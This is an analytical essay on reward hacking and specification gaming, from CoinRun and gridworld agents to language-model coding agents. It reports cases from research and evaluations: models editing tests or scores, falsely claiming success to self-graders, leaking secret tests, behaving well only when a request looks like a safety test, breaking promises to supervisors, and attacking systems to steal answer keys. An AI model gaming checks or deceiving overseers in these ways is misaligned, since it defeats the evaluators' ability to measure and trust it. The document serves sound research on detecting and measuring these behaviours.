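Background knowledge could make more difference in CoinRun, where going to the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same reward in training. Even a slight tendency to approach objects that stand out might have led the agent to the coin. But people also know that moving up and to the right usually means progress in a video game, as Dubey and colleagues point out, and that would favour the end of the level. Background knowledge adds cues, some of which will be wrong for a given game.

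A more worrying explanation is that agents acquire goals of their own. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on AI safety, argues that this can happen because some agents choose between plans using a learned estimate of value, not the reward itself. Training brings the estimate close to the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones. An agent with an original plan is in a new situation, so it may pursue something the reward doesn't favour. The essay compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding.

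The boat doesn't support this argument, since it pursued the score it was trained on, and the essay classes the boat race as specification gaming. CoinRun seems closer because the agent's behaviour did depart from the reward, but the mechanism is different. The agent's actor chose each action without planning or consulting the critic's estimate of value. The agent had the goal of reaching the end only in Shah and colleagues' behavioural sense. CoinRun doesn't refute the essay either, since the essay is mostly about future systems that would make plans.

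People select these stories for being odd, so the stories don't show how often such behaviour occurs. The boat, for example, is only one agent in one game. Still, its behaviour was real, and the lagoon gave it more reward than the race did.

Selection is a weaker objection to CoinRun. Experimenters chose a game in which they expected a failure, but they then varied the coin's position and measured the results over many levels. The choice of game can't explain why moving the coin changed how often the agent reached it. Neither case shows how common such failures are, and evidence from other fields doesn't show this either. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of shortcut learning, calls for more tests beyond classification (assigning inputs to categories).

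The designer's mistake best explains the boat's behaviour. For CoinRun, a better explanation is that the training levels left the goal open and something in the learning process favoured running right. Background knowledge might have led the agent to behave differently, but explaining what it did doesn't require assuming that it had a goal in any richer sense.

### Do agents attend to things?

It is natural to say that a Pong agent "attends to" the opponent's paddle or "treats it as relevant". Whether these words describe a mechanism depends partly on what they mean when applied to people.

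Reward affects what people notice as well as what agents notice. In *Reinforcement learning*, a review for philosophers of mind, Haas reports that reward guides people's attention more precisely than an object's location or salience does. Reward can also affect what people see. If one eye is shown a face and the other a house, people usually see the pictures alternate rather than blend. When experimenters reward one of the pictures, people are more likely to see it, and when they punish one, people are more likely to see the other.

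An intervention test can show that an agent's behaviour depends on an object. For the agent to attend to the object, something in the agent must also select information about that object and hold other information back. An ordinary image network processes the whole screen at every step, so a bright patch on a saliency map doesn't establish selection. The "attention" that Beylier and colleagues measured, which is a share of relevance, doesn't establish it either.

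Finding a part of the network that controls which object's information reaches the later layers would be better evidence of attention. If researchers altered that part without changing the screen, the agent's behaviour should come to depend on a different object. If it did, "attention" would describe how the agent works as well as the result of a measurement.

"Treats as relevant" can mean only that the agent relies on a cue, which an intervention test is enough to show. But the phrase often suggests that the agent has a concept of the object, so that it recognises a ball as a ball. If it does, its behaviour should survive changes that leave the object's role alone. The PPO agent in Breakout failed this test, with its score falling from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball turned red, although both worked as before. The agent saw the game in greyscale, so the new colour reached it only as a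 change in brightness. A person who says that this agent "watches the ball" is probably crediting it with too much. Agents that work from a list of objects pass the colour test, but only because their designers supplied the categories.

The same difficulty arises with "wants". Haas distinguishes reward from *expected value*, the reward a situation is expected to lead to. For example, grinding coffee beans may not be rewarding, but it has expected value because it leads to coffee. On her theory, an organism desires something if it assigns reward or expected value to it, whether or not it is aware of doing so. On a rival theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about.

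Haas is writing about organisms, but her definition and its rival can both be applied to the CoinRun agent. The critic assigned the most value to the place just in front of the wall, so on Haas's theory the agent would want to be there. The agent's actions took it past that place and further to the right, so on the rival theory it would want to go right. The claim that the agent "wants to reach the wall" is therefore unclear until we know which part of the network it refers to. Human values and actions can also conflict, as when someone's will is weak, so the conflict doesn't prove that the agent has no desires, but we need to define "want" before we can test whether the agent wants anything.

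In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) asks whether the features that lead networks to misclassify adversarial examples belong to the world at all. Adversarial examples are images altered so that a network misclassifies them although people aren't fooled. The features may be real but open only to "alien" perception, or they may be artefacts of deep learning, like the flares that a lens adds to a photograph. An artefact can help with prediction, but scientists usually treat it as an obstacle to understanding. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggests that adversarial examples result at least partly from shortcut learning, so the question bears on game-playing agents too.

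Buckner connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose "grue" describes anything green that is examined before a certain date and anything blue that isn't. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Our preference for "green" doesn't come from the observations. CoinRun's training levels likewise supported "go to the coin" and "go to the end" equally, and most people would prefer the first only because they already think of coins as things to collect.

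The opponent's paddle in Pong follows the ball, and anyone can see this once they look for it, so the cue is neither alien nor an artefact. Both the readable agents and the image-based ones relied on it, which also suggests that the cue comes from the game and not from one kind of network. The sensitivity to colour in Breakout may be different. IMPALA kept about a quarter of its score after the colour change, while PPO lost almost all of its score. If other networks trained on the same images ignored the colour, that would be evidence that PPO's dependence on it was an artefact.

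## Agents that have learned from human text

A *language model* is first trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly written by people, which gives it much of the background knowledge that agents trained from scratch lack. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. It can work as an agent if a program gives it a description of the situation and carries out the action it writes in reply. Its background knowledge might help it avoid the mistakes that agents trained from scratch make.

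Language-model agents make some of these mistakes anyway. One explanation is that the agent did not know what its designer wanted, in which case stating the goal clearly should solve the problem. Another is that it knew but followed the reward instead. Its behaviour should then depend on what it has learned about the reward, even if the designer's wishes stay the same.

### Gridworlds in text

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models the nine gridworlds that Leike and colleagues had built for agents that learn from scratch. The model receives each grid as a block of characters, with A for the agent and other symbols for things such as lava. The prompt also lists the four possible moves and the model's last four steps. The model is asked to reply with some reasoning and one move. An episode lasts up to 50 steps.

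Like the original tomato garden, each game keeps an *observed reward*, which it pays out, and a *hidden reward* for what the designer wants. The two can differ in five of the nine games. The table gives the averages for four of those five, with observed reward first and hidden reward second. None of the models had any training on the games. (The two Qwen models come from the company Alibaba, and the "Thinking" version writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers.)

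| Model | Boat race | Tomato watering | Absent supervisor | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 / −14.00 | 10.72 / 3.64 | 14.81 / 0.41 | −46.55 / −45.92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 / 12.66 | 13.26 / 3.41 | 28.09 / 13.39 | −33.36 / −17.77 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 / −9.06 | 5.01 / 5.01 | 22.49 / 5.39 | −8.92 / 30.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 / 48.42 | 7.78 / 3.78 | 25.80 / 12.30 | −1.64 / 41.27 |

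In the tomato garden, where stepping into a bucket makes every plant look watered, GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41. The gap suggests it spent time in the bucket. Qwen3-Instruct had no gap and kept the most plants actually watered, though only about a third of the estimated maximum.

Çağatan and Zhao call such gaps specification gaming, but the models had no way of knowing what the game rewarded. The published prompts contain no reward, although the paper describes the observed reward as what the agent perceives. GPT-5-mini could see the plants change when it stepped into the bucket, and it may have taken this as a sign of success. It may also have gone there only because the square had an unusual symbol, and the scores would be the same in either case.

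The gap between observed and hidden reward in the absent-supervisor game is similarly ambiguous. A short route to the goal crosses a square with a penalty. The hidden reward always includes this penalty, but the observed reward includes it only when a supervisor is present. All four models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, so all four had a gap. But an agent exploiting the supervisor's absence would take the long route when the supervisor was present, so it is more likely that these models didn't treat the supervisor as relevant.

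The boat race is a small game similar to CoastRunners. The agent earns reward for entering squares marked with arrows in the right direction. GPT-5-mini got into a loop between two squares, stepping onto an arrow and straight back off it. In the episode that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate, the loop began after step 36, and the model continued even though it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth.

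This looks like the boat in the lagoon, but GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of only 9.43, while Qwen3-Thinking, which drove proper laps, averaged 24.07. GPT-5-mini had no reward in its prompt and scored poorly, so it may just have been stuck.

A good hidden reward can also be misleading. In the interruption game, a square marked I sometimes shuts the agent down, and the designer wants an agent that does nothing to avoid or disable the shutdown. Qwen3-Thinking had the best hidden reward, 41.27, but it behaved safely because it mistook the I for an item to collect, as its reasoning showed. It walked straight onto the square, and when the shutdown came it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". An intervention test could replace the I with another symbol and check whether the safe behaviour persists.

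Çağatan and Zhao also tested whether the models failed because the prompt didn't state the goal. When they told Qwen3-Instruct to complete laps of the boat race, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They note that this is far below the 48.42 that Qwen3-Thinking reached with no stated goal, and conclude that the prompt is not the main problem. That seems too strong, since one added sentence closed more than half the gap between the two models. The observed reward also rose, from −19.94 to 6.82. If Qwen3-Instruct had been gaming the observed reward, that score would have been higher before the goal was stated, so the model seems to have lacked both the goal and some of the skill to reach it.

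### Training on the observed reward

The reward does reach the model in Çağatan and Zhao's other experiments, in which they trained four smaller Qwen models by reinforcement learning. The training program runs four attempts from the same starting point and compares their total rewards $R_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

The program makes the choices in attempt $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four attempts at the boat race earn 22, 21, 20 and 5 points. The first three are above the average of 17, so the program reinforces the choices made in them. If the boat looped in all three, the program reinforces looping, and it can't reinforce laps unless at least one attempt includes them.

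Before training, all the models scored very badly on both observed and hidden reward in the boat race. After training, the two largest models had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, and they had settled into the same back-and-forth loop. This time it is fair to call the loop specification gaming, because training on the observed reward produced it.

Çağatan and Zhao explain the result as a failure of exploration, in which models competent enough to find the nearest source of reward at once never try anything else. This is plausible, but the reward may not favour laps even for an agent that does try them. Suppose that entering an arrow correctly earns 3 points, that every step loses 1 point, and that every second square is an arrow. Two steps along the track then earn $3 - 2 = 1$ point, as do a step onto an arrow and a step back. Over 50 steps both policies would earn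 25 points, close to the actual scores of about 22 for the trained loops and 24.07 for Qwen3-Thinking's laps.

The same caution applies to the remedies, none of which worked:

- Judging individual steps instead of whole episodes led to the same behaviour in the two games where they tried it.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in the absent-supervisor game but did not prevent it.
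- A history of ten steps instead of two, which might have helped a model notice that it was repeating itself, made no difference.
- A small bonus for varied output changed nothing, and a larger one made the models incoherent.

All of these leave the reward unchanged. When the supervisor is absent, the short route earns more observed reward than the long one, so even an agent that had explored both thoroughly would take the short one. The failures are therefore weak evidence about whether a better reward would have helped.

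The paper's summary also makes the training sound more harmful than it was, reporting that optimising the observed reward fails to improve the hidden reward and can make it worse. In the absent-supervisor game, the largest model's observed and hidden rewards both started at −62.50 and rose to about 40 and 25, although Çağatan and Zhao had to stop those runs before they converged. In the boat race, the hidden reward for the two largest models rose from between −29 and −23 to about 0. Training improved both rewards, and a gap opened between them because the observed reward rose further.

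A different failure appeared in a game where the observed and hidden rewards are the same. The agent has to cross an island to a goal without stepping into water. Most of the trained models headed for the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. The agent loses a point for each step, so one that drowns after 3 steps loses far fewer points than one that wanders for 50, and training reinforced drowning over wandering. Reaching the goal would have earned much more, and the largest model learned to do so in one run.

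Results from these grids may not apply to other agents. Some of the failures came from misreading the map. GPT-5-mini, for example, wrote that it was below a clear gap and then moved up into lava. The models were small or already old by 2026. Çağatan and Zhao withheld the goal partly so that the models would not recognise games published in 2017, but people normally tell a language-model agent what they want. The grids are more useful for studying training with little compute than for predicting how capable agents behave.

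### When the scorer becomes the cue

Programming agents are told what to do, and their gaming looks more deliberate. A task usually comes with tests, small programs that check whether the agent's code gives the right answers. Passing the tests is a proxy for doing what the user asked. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an environment where an agent can pass by writing the expected answers into its code or by editing the test files. The paper reports explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and finds that a language model was very good at spotting the unambiguous cases.

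An agent can learn during training to look for the tests that score its code. If the tests in one task out of five check something that the request never mentions, an agent that does exactly what the request says passes 80 per cent of the tasks, while one that finds the tests and writes code to satisfy them passes every task. These unusual tasks push the agent towards satisfying the tests, whereas the few CoinRun levels with a moved coin pushed the agent towards the intended goal.

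The forum essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites an OpenAI audit of part of a well-known programming benchmark, in which 18.8 per cent of the audited tasks had tests for unstated requirements. Whether training tasks are as faulty isn't public. The essay also suggests that many training environments contain no simulated user the agent could tell that it is stuck. An agent that honestly gave up would then never be rewarded, while one that searched for loopholes sometimes would be. The essay describes these ideas as speculative and has no direct evidence about the environments that companies use.

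Experiments with planted loopholes support the general idea. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study in which a team led by Pin-Yu Chen trained language models on four flawed tasks. In one, a model had to return its solution in a file that also held its score, and models learned to change the score. In another, models graded their own answers and an auditor only sometimes checked. Say that claiming to be right earns 1 point, a false claim that the auditor catches costs $c$ points, and admitting an error earns nothing. If the auditor checks a share $a$ of the answers, a false claim earns on average

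$$(1 - a) - a\,c,$$

which is positive whenever $a$ is below $1/(1+c)$. With a penalty of 4 points, lying pays unless the auditor checks at least one answer in five. (These numbers are invented.) Chen's models did learn to claim success whatever the truth when audits were rare.

In a third task, harmful and harmless requests happened to come in different writing styles, and the models learned to go by the style. They behaved safely when a request read like a safety test and unsafely when it read like an ordinary message. The fourth task rewarded summaries for sharing words with a reference text, and the models produced summaries that scored well but were less useful. IBM Research reports that the shortcuts carried over to new tasks and to other models trained on the first model's output, but gives no rates.

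Reinforcement learning seems to matter outside such planted cases too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks with tools. It finds substantially more reward hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had additional reinforcement learning. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

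Agents that target the scorer are also hard to measure. In June, METR (2026), which independently tests AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half of the time. METR counts exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

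| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure probably underestimates the model, because it may have been able to do the task honestly and not tried. Counting it as a success measures how well the model finds loopholes as well as how well it programs. Leaving the attempts out would seem fairer, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and adds that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had to approve the report, though METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

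In August 2026, METR reported that agents in another evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to find out how its scorer worked.

### Knowing what the designer wants

The results from METR and *EvilGenie* show that agents exploit scorers, but an agent might do so because it infers that any method is allowed. To test this, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted loopholes in text games such as Wordle. The agent could look through files, including one that held the solution and another that exposed a bug in the game's code. Because the researchers had planted the loopholes, a program could detect when the agent used them, and no one had to judge the agent's intentions.

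All five models in this experiment hacked less when the prompt explicitly forbade it, so some of the hacking seems to come from unclear instructions, but none of the rates fell to zero. For most models and games, hacking also became more common as games got harder. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain this well, because the rules are just as clear in a hard game. Harder games also didn't always give the agents more time to look around, since the researchers made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses.

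Opening the solution file counted as a hack whether or not the agent used what it found, even though an agent that was only browsing might open the file before it knew what was inside. The rates also depended heavily on the loophole, so a single figure for how prone a model is to hacking would hide large differences. On average, the twelve models exploited the bug in 34.8 per cent of attempts (each a series of three games) but tampered with an opponent's instructions in only 3.8 per cent. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60 per cent of attempts and altered them in 5.7 per cent.

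Changing what the model has learned about the scorer can separate the two explanations more directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished at any cost.

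Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

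Both copies had documents about what the leaders wanted. The late version kept its promise less often in the first condition, although following the leaders would have led it to do so more often. It often stated this choice in its written reasoning. Following the reward explains this result well, while not knowing the designer's intention can't easily explain it.

The documents might also have changed behaviour just by mentioning honesty or task completion so often. The reversed documents help to control for this, since both sets discuss both subjects. For tests with neutral matters of coding style, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, defines the measure as

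$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Here $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$. In the first term, the documents describe a grader $G$ that rewards the feature and another authority $D$ that prefers its opposite. The second term swaps these preferences. The gap would be near 0 for a model that ignores both, 1 for a model that always obeys the grader, and −1 for a model that always obeys the other authority.

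The preference for the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, trended upwards during o3's training. The preferences changed much less when the documents set users, developers and a fictional European law against one another, so the models didn't simply become more responsive to authority in general. The method also worked on models whose leanings the researchers knew. A model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit tests had a gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

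Højmark and colleagues compare their subject to CoinRun because doing what the grader rewards looks the same as doing what the developer intends whenever the grader is right. They altered what the model had learned about the grader to tell the two apart, just as researchers moved the coin in CoinRun. They call the tendency to do what the grader rewards *reward-seeking* and distinguish it from reward hacking. A model might skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without representing the grader at all, and a reward-seeking model might behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

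That last possibility has some support from a model that researchers at Anthropic trained to cheat. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues describe training a large model in 80 environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. The starting model never did this. Yet the trained model appeared aligned in evaluations with no clear grader and no rewarded way to misbehave. A scorer's presence seems to have been a cue for the misbehaviour, although a single model trained on deliberately chosen loopholes is limited evidence about ordinary training.

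Information about the designer's wishes can still greatly affect what a model learns during training. In late 2025, Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a model hints about ways to cheat and then trained it on some of Anthropic's real programming environments. According to the paper's abstract, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The model must therefore have been using the prompt's information about the designer's wishes.

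Ordinary safety training, which used chat-like prompts, made the model behave well in chats but not in longer tasks where it acted as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked, as did more varied safety training, but removing examples of cheating from the training data did not. Prevention requires someone to find the loopholes before the model does. Anthropic has since written, in an assessment of security incidents involving its models, that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.
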